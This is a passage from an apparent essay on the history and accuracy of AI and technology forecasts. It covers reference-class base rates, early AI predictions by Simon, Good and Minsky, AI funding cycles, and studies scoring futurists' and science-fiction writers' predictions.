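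His complaint partly applies to the figures for AGI. Davidson calls his approach an outside view, and it does ignore the details of AI research. But a class with two members, or a list of eleven successes, has far less evidence behind it than the British uplift for railways. Nobody has checked whether first-trial probabilities chosen this way would have given good forecasts in the past. Davidson suggests checking this on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter.

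In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether AI belongs in any class of past events. Hanson classed it with the great accelerations in human history. He estimated that the economy had doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years or so under farming and every fifteen years under industry. After another jump of similar size, it would double within weeks.

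Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when a new case comes from the same process as the old ones, as when a student who has always handed in essays late predicts the date of the next one. He argued that farming and industry had not changed the human brain, whereas an AI that could improve its own design would change what had produced all the earlier progress, so he saw no reason to expect it to follow the old pattern. He preferred to reason from causes, even if this yielded only rough conclusions without dates. Hanson answered that people should trust an abstraction on unfamiliar cases only after it has worked on familiar ones, and that economists had tested their ideas about growth far more than anyone had tested ideas about self-improving machines.

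Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about what makes a reference class suitable. Cases belong together when similar causes produce their results, so three accelerations with different causes make a weak class. But Hanson is right that "this time the causes are different" is a very common claim, and people who make it should expect others to ask for evidence. His example also shows that the outside view can produce extreme forecasts, since he used only past cases and projected an economy that doubles in weeks.

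### Choosing and reporting a class

Robin Hanson, another of Davidson's reviewers, begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that make readers dig for key assumptions scattered through the text. A base rate usually depends on four or five choices, which a forecaster can state in a few lines. Following some simple rules would reduce most of the problems described above.

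- Fix the claim first, then choose the class, and only then work out the number. Someone who sees the numbers first will find reasons to like one of the classes.
- Say what the members have in common that would make them succeed or fail at similar rates. "Things people got excited about" is a poor class if excitement had little to do with the result.
- Count the failures and the projects that are still running. If the only available list consists of successes, admit it and adjust downwards.
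- Try at least three classes and publish the result of each. If they range from 3% to 8%, the reader should see the range as well as the preferred figure.
- State when the counting starts, what counts as an attempt and how many there have been. Moving the start of AI research from 1956 to 5000 BC cut the estimate by a factor of about twenty before Davidson corrected for the pace of progress.
- Round the answer. Davidson thinks that only the first significant figure of his results means anything.
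- Give the date of the base rate and name the evidence it leaves out, so that nobody mistakes it for a final forecast or counts that evidence twice when revising it.

For AGI, a statement that follows these rules might read: "As of the end of 2026, the estimated probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 3%. This estimate is based on 70 calendar years without success since 1956 and assumes that a scientific field has a 25% chance of reaching a goal of this kind within a century. First-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100 would give 1% to 6%, and counting researchers or computation instead of years would give a higher estimate. The estimate does not take into account what AI systems can do."

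## Predictions about AI that came too early

Sceptics often cite the many past announcements that AGI was about to arrive as a reason to doubt new ones. Muehlhauser (2016), working for Open Philanthropy, traced the best-known early forecasts to their original texts and read them in context. He found that the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s was real, but that later writers have often exaggerated it.

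### A chess champion by 1967

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a future Nobel laureate in economics, told an audience of operations researchers that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the talk with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, including Simon's list of what he expected within ten years:

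- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics took seriously as art.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon had some grounds for confidence. His audience used computers for problems they could put into numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's problems are different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words and has only a vague idea of what a good result would be. Simon, Newell and the programmer Clifford Shaw had built a program that looked for proofs in logic by trying promising steps, much as a person might. Other machines could tell an A from an O, play a fair game of draughts and compose in the manner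 of Palestrina. But Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few".

Simon's chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. His prediction about a theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s, although a human had thought of the conjecture. The prediction about psychology never came true, and the one about music is hard to judge because Simon didn't say which critics would count. He also said that machines would one day handle the whole range of problems that human minds do, but he gave no date more specific than "a visible future".

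### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted forecast, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, including work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

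Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing a job. Suppose that in one day a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 roofs, and a person can write 2 reports or mend 1 roof. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each roof it mends, while the person gives up only 2. It therefore makes sense for the person to mend roofs. Simon's famous sentence was about what machines would be able to do, but the rest of the passage was about which jobs employers would give them. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) thinks Simon's 1960 forecasts about work held up remarkably well.

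Muehlhauser takes the passage as a sign that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI at all. This seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Simon's other statements from 1960 also suggest that he was predicting it. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh quotes him as predicting that machines would be technically able to replace people in every role in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The context shows that Simon wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but he still expected such machines far too soon.

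### Good's dates and Minsky's denial

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989. His guess was conditional on someone building one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million. His plan was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one like a human baby, and then, for a little more money, one like the baby Newton.

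Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, said only that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would probably be built before the end of the century. In Good (1970), *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he expected it in 1994, give or take ten years. Over eleven years, his central estimate had moved fifteen years later. He deserves credit for stating his uncertainty and revising his estimate in public, but his ranges were much too narrow.

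Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". This was too early, but he is better known for a prediction that the journalist Brad Darrach attributed to him in *Life* magazine in 1970. Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky said that Darrach had made this up, and he wrote a long rebuttal.

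There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute robot his article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed Shakey could explore the moon for months without help, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, one of the researchers, said the team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's time there and had never given him a demonstration.

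Minsky's denial doesn't prove that he was cautious in 1970. He later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing this view is from 1981, after a decade of disappointment had made caution more common.

### Colleagues who were not convinced

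At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was also ready to bet that the 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no computer expert, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast as the 704.

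Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel. He said computers were good at long calculations but poor at recognising patterns and making judgements, and that these tasks might need a different kind of machine. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs like Simon's. But he thought machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future".

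The first known survey of AI predictions, in 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, reported the results in 1973. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from human thought. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% unless many of them chose exactly 20 years.

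In the survey, 59% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2022. That isn't especially cautious, but the answers don't support the claim that the whole field expected thinking machines at any moment. The survey also came after sixteen years of setbacks, and there is no survey from around 1960 to show whether Simon or Shannon was more typical then.

Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He can't be sure, because he already knew how things had turned out.

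### Why the early forecasts failed

Many early programs worked only in a simplified world. The most famous was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. It answered typed questions about coloured blocks on a simulated table and moved them on request. It could even answer whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object supporting it. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the published conversation and the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

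Toy worlds also hid how quickly planning by search becomes impractical. The number of action sequences a program has to consider grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 sequences. With fifty actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly 100 quadrillion, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times as fast would need about three years, but two more steps would multiply the work by 2,500. Success with a few blocks was therefore weak evidence that the same method would work in a kitchen.

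Chess misled the first generation of AI researchers, who believed, according to a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, that whoever understood great chess would have understood the core of human thought. But many brilliant people play chess badly, and some brilliant players are otherwise unremarkable. Deep Blue eventually beat the world champion largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. Simon's chess prediction had come true, but general intelligence wasn't much closer.

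The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the reasoning behind these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He thought AI researchers had mistaken a first success for the beginning of steady progress, like someone who climbs a tree and claims to be on the way to the moon. *Fortune* magazine called this error the "first-step fallacy" in 1982. A first step is evidence of progress only if more steps of the same kind lead to the goal, and nobody had shown that they did.

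Muehlhauser expected little from Dreyfus, who had written his dissertation on Heidegger, but he found Dreyfus's 1965 report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Readers who took him literally would have ruled out later systems that ran on digital computers but learned from data.

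Other critics reached a similar conclusion with worse arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, made machine intelligence impossible. He never explained why the theorem would stop a machine but not a brain. Taube was right to doubt the optimists, but his argument was no help in predicting whether or when AI would arrive.

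### Funding cuts and the expert systems boom

Popular histories usually say that the broken promises led to the first "AI winter" after 1973. That year the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council, and the government withdrew support from most university research in the field. In the United States, Congress barred the military's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose.

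Haigh doubts that this amounted to an AI winter. The council had commissioned Lighthill to justify cutting off Michie's laboratory, and Congress acted out of concern about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War. Meanwhile the field kept growing, and membership of the main American association of AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts hurt a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the field's memoirs.

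The AI boom of the 1980s was about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules, ran the program on test cases and corrected the rules behind each mistake. One system, XCON, which started with 480 rules, checked customers' orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the American and British governments responded with programmes of their own. By 1988 the AI industry was worth billions of dollars. Nilsson (1984) had already asked, in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, whether machines that could reason and judge would put people out of work.

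Veterans of the field were nervous in 1984. At a conference that year, Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI Winter" in which the military's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, start-ups would collapse and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He called this unlikely. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, says that by the end of the decade it was happening just as he had described.

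XCON worked, but it was expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. Customers who had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it. In the terms Dev used for Amodei's forecast, the capability existed for some narrow tasks, but adoption failed.

### Radiologists, robotaxis and code

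Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, then added that it might take ten. Software now helps read many kinds of scan, but Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

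Even if Hinton had been right about images, his advice to stop training radiologists wouldn't have followed, because reading images is only part of their job. Radiologists also decide which scans to order, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures, and cheaper readings can lead hospitals to order more scans.

The series of missed dates was longer for self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand" the years until ordinary people could use them. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said, "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year." Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Google's project, now called Waymo, offered driverless rides to the public in part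 of Phoenix in 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. In 2025 it reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week across several American cities.

Brin's forecast was a few years too early, and Zimmer's was wrong by a wide margin. A passenger in Phoenix could take a driverless taxi while people in most of the country couldn't, so whether self-driving cars had arrived depended on where you lived.

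In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all code everywhere, there was no good evidence that AI was writing 90% of it by September 2025. His company, Anthropic, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and the figure dates from eight months after his deadline for 90% and two months after his date for "essentially all". The forecast seems to have been too early, but someone who had dismissed it as another prediction like Simon's would have been much further from the truth about Anthropic.

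### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected the experts to do badly. People develop good judgement when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as chess players do. Nobody who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets that kind of feedback. The two researchers also distinguished work that needs only money and effort, which managers can often schedule fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Many forecasters calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and assumed that AI would follow, without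 showing that no new ideas were necessary.

The forecasts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. The paper's most quoted conclusion was that experts and non-experts predict alike. Of the 62 forecasts it called expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 it called non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the popular joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save their own lives.

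That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority", roughly meaning an expert's opinion without further argument. There were 62 such entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. Ray Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, was listed under "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

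Armstrong then sorted the forecasts again by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions look quite different, and the people trying to build AGI are the most optimistic. This removes the original reason for treating the groups as interchangeable, but it doesn't show that any group is more accurate. Predictions still cluster 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "everyone else", although the cluster is modest among ordinary AI researchers and the numbers are small.

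The similarity between failed and recent forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only forecasts whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, so a prediction made in 2000 for 2060 could not have been among the failures. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, still concluded from five case studies that experts tend to be overconfident. The wide disagreement in the 2012 data supports that conclusion even without the misread column, since forecasts fifty years apart can't all be close to the truth.

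### "AI has been overhyped before"

Many people draw a general lesson from this history, which goes something like this:

1. Experts have repeatedly announced that human-level AI was near.
2. Their announcements turned out to be wrong.
3. Today's announcements come from similar people with similar reasons.
4. So today's announcements deserve little belief.

The record of AI predictions that came too early is smaller than the word "repeatedly" suggests. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met in the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Friends who share assumptions can all make the same mistake, so their forecasts don't count as separate tests. Most of Kruel's interviewees also gave dates that had not yet arrived when Muehlhauser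 counted the forecasts.

The 1980s don't fit the story well either. The collection contains only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from trends in computing power, not from excitement about expert systems. Investors in those systems lost money on narrow products that were too expensive to maintain. Their losses are a poor comparison for a claim about AGI but a much better one for Amodei's warning about office jobs, and they support Dev's doubts about adoption.

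The argument's biggest weakness is that a technology may be predicted too early and still arrive. In 1996 a sceptic about computer chess could have pointed to 39 years of failure since Simon's talk, and to Kasparov's victory over Deep Blue that February. Kasparov lost the rematch the next year. Haigh notes that overoptimistic forecasts about computer graphics, databases and online communication also eventually came true. Premature forecasts are common both for technologies that arrive and for those that never do, so they are weak evidence about whether a technology will arrive.

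The record is a reason to put little weight on an expert's enthusiasm. If researchers would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was, their announcements should neither raise nor lower anyone's estimate, just as Amodei's repeated warning didn't change Dev's. Someone who lowers their estimate because AGI failed to arrive in the 1970s is also likely to count the same evidence twice, since Davidson's base rate already includes those years.

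A sceptic can check whether today's forecasters have "similar reasons". The toy-world objection, which was strong against SHRDLU, is weak against a system that writes most of a large company's code. The objection to chess as a proxy may still apply, because a machine could write excellent code and still be unable to do much of a lawyer's job. A sceptic who wants to use Dreyfus's argument today should say which further step is missing and why more progress of the current kind won't supply it.

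This history gives the most reason to doubt predictions with precise dates. Hinton can say he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he may be right. Dev can't excuse Amodei's prediction in the same way, because the claim he is judging has a deadline of May 2030 and will be false even if half of entry-level office jobs disappear in 2040.

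## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Simon and Minsky were forecasting a technology that they were trying to build, so their record can't show how well people forecast technology in general. Several researchers have tried to measure this by marking every prediction in an old collection right or wrong. The share marked right is below 5% for some forecasters and collections and above 85% for others, but much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers marked the predictions.

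### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each item as 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

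The experts judged about 45 of the hundred forecasts correct. They gave their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to those of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field.

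The pass mark was strict. If six experts thought an innovation had arrived and gave it a 2, while two thought it hadn't and gave it a 3, the average was 2.25 and the forecast failed. The wording of forecasts also mattered, because it is much easier to agree on whether homes receive satellite broadcasts than on whether there are "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

A hit rate of 45% isn't obviously bad, since the list included innovations as ambitious as hibernation. Nobody polled other experts about the same items in 1967, so there is nothing to compare it with. The bigger problem is Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list, which could mean several things. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) tried to infer what they meant from their next list, of 25 less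 likely innovations. They described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which covers probabilities from 17% to 83%. They must therefore have put the first hundred above 83%.

Someone who gave each of a hundred innovations a 92% chance and saw 45 of them arrive would have an average Brier score of 0.47 (lower is better). Giving each a 50% chance would score 0.25. Kahn and Wiener may have chosen their innovations fairly well, but they were so overconfident that their forecasts scored worse than 50% guesses would have.

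### How a forecast can be both right and wrong

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) scored predictions that named a year. It counted a prediction as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast five years ahead could miss by a year and a half, and one twenty years ahead by six years. Even with this wider margin, only 14% of forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38–39% of those that looked up to ten years ahead.

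Kott and Perconti (2018) summarise those success rates in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, but the forecasts they collected themselves did far better. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged the statements, and the average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

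Forecasters of weapons probably aren't five times as good as other forecasters, because the studies scored forecasts by different rules. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a certain kind of drone for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call this right, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would call it wrong, because the drone came fifteen years early and their rule allowed only about seven years' leeway. Kott and Perconti were also generous about what counted as existing, accepting a prototype that had passed its tests in any country, even if no army had bought it.

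Kott and Perconti also offered a still more generous measure, which counts a statement as correct if it pointed to a line of research that had made progress and still looked promising. By that measure, 89% were correct. This test seems too easy, since fusion power would have passed it in every decade since the 1950s without supplying electricity to any home. Kott and Perconti worked for the Army's research laboratory and wanted to know whether such forecasts could guide research spending, so promising directions mattered to them. The 0.76 is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a technology will arrive, but it is an average across statements from several people, who sometimes disagreed. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, while another expected no such guns on any air or ground vehicle, and the average includes both forecasts.

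The collections do agree that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather and process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as guns and armour. Albright found the same gap in forecasts made thirty years earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. Albright suspected that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. That seems more likely than computing being inherently easier to predict. Simon was also forecasting what computers would do, but he had no trend in machine intelligence to extend, and he was wrong by decades.

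Fye and colleagues also found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits Hinton's defence that he had the direction right and the timing wrong. But the forecasts they studied were as likely to be too late as too early, which is surprising given the overoptimistic AI predictions of the 1950s and 1960s. A Scientific American report card on Isaac Asimov's predictions concluded instead that almost every new technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. Both may be true, since one finding concerns corporate planners and the other concerns novelists. A technology that never arrives has no arrival date, so comparing predicted and actual dates can leave out the worst cases of optimism.

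### Three novelists and a futurist

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply is that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. To test this, he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He picked them because they are famous for their stories, so he couldn't be accused of choosing people known for having been right.

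Arb left out the fiction and searched about a third of the three men's essays, books and interviews for predictions. Its scorers marked each one correct, incorrect or unclear, and rated how far it departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the counts used in the table, which cover predictions at least thirty years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Unclear | Share correct, leaving out unclear | Share correct, counting unclear as wrong | Difficult predictions correct |
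|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to hover a foot or two off the ground. Clarke expected satellites to let people do business from Tahiti as easily as from London, and robot explorers to be "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

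Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine", meaning that the writers did about as well as you might expect of thoughtful people who put in very little effort. He adds that today's AI forecasts involve far more work. Leech (2022), speaking for Arb in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, is slightly less positive, judging that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

A blogger who wanted to know which ways of predicting work started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% for accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted for decades that machines will soon overtake people, scored 7%. Kurzweil claims 86%, but the blogger got 7% by checking a list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of the higher figure.

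Karnofsky cites two projects in which other people checked predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong. Of those for 2019, 52% were flatly false, and the false or mostly false ones outnumbered the true or mostly true ones by nearly three to one. Kurzweil's hit rate is therefore 86%, about 50%, about 25% or 7%, depending on who scores the predictions and which ones they include.

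Karnofsky and the blogger reached different results partly because they chose different people. Karnofsky chose novelists who made predictions on the side, while the blogger started from a list of famous futurists, and people with a bold vision are more likely to be on such a list. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year annually, when the true figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

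The difficulty of the predictions explains more of the differences in accuracy. For contrast with the futurists, the blogger also looked at a few people he remembered as having a decent record. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100% because he mostly bets against other people's dramatic predictions. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Of the seventeen predictions of his that Arb's scorers rated difficult, he got one right. The difficulty ratings are also guesses, since the scorers knew what had happened and had to imagine how strange each prediction would have sounded in 1950.

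The remaining differences between accuracy figures come from the scoring rules. Arb's percentages leave out unclear cases, and counting those as wrong lowers Asimov's score by nine percentage points. A scorer who gives half marks for partly correct predictions will get a higher figure than one who requires every clause to be true.

Karnofsky's reading seems right as a reply to someone who thinks nobody can say anything useful about the next fifty years, since Asimov's prediction about phones is a counterexample. But his reading gives little support to any particular forecast about AI, because a 44% hit rate on one novelist's casual remarks can't be applied to a claim of a different kind and difficulty. The blogger's numbers can't be applied either, but his diagnosis of Kurzweil is useful. Kurzweil extended curves without asking what was producing them, and kept using the method after it had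 failed.

### Why these records teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for a good study of forecasts ten or more years ahead and didn't find one. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he gives seven reasons why the existing records are hard to learn from.

Vagueness is the most familiar difficulty in checking forecasts. A forecast from 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet might satisfy this in almost any decade, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants in 2000, but researchers trying to score this found two sources, neither of which had a figure for 2000.

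Past forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend, to show whether their forecasts were better than an easy guess.

Muehlhauser gives three more reasons. Most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. When one group did better than another, it is rarely clear why, because no one had randomly assigned forecasters to methods. Forecasters today may also have training or methods that their predecessors lacked, so even a clear result from 1967 might not apply to them.

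The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his long-running study of political experts, but by 2005 only a few of his ten-year questions had come due. People often cite the study as showing that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years, but Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy had moved towards chance by less than he had supposed.

All these collections score only predictions that something will happen, so a technology that arrived without being predicted doesn't count against any forecaster. Kott and Perconti admit this, and call a failure to foresee a technology just as serious as a false alarm. A careful sceptic's mistakes are mostly failures of this kind, so examples of them have to come from other sources.

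### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had discovered the atomic nucleus, and researchers in his laboratory had split lithium the year before by firing protons at it. Each split released more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

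The speech annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London and read about it in *The Times*. Soon afterwards, he thought of a way round Rutherford's difficulty. Neutrons have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and the four eight. After eighty steps, a single neutron would have produced about 10²⁴. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and four years later a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

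Rutherford's calculations were correct for the method he had in mind, but he wrongly treated that method's failure as a reason to dismiss every other. James Chadwick had announced the neutron in a 1932 paper from Rutherford's own laboratory, so the particle that a workable method needed was already known.

Szilard was also confident without knowing which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he spent years testing the wrong ones. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer much point in maintaining it. He took this back a few weeks later, when he heard about uranium fission. An observer in 1933 could reasonably have given atomic power within ten years a 5% chance. That would still have justified watching the experiments, while dismissing the idea as "moonshine" gave no reason to watch them. The story is also famous because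 Szilard turned out to be right, and stories about physicists who read a dismissive speech and had an idea that led nowhere are rarely told.

### Forecasters who expected too little of AI

AI now provides better-documented examples of forecasts that were too cautious, because organisers have asked forecasters for probabilities and then checked them. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that the forecasters expected the best system to solve 12.7% of the problems by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. That month Google announced Minerva, which solved about 50%.

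The contest's superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments, underestimated progress by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

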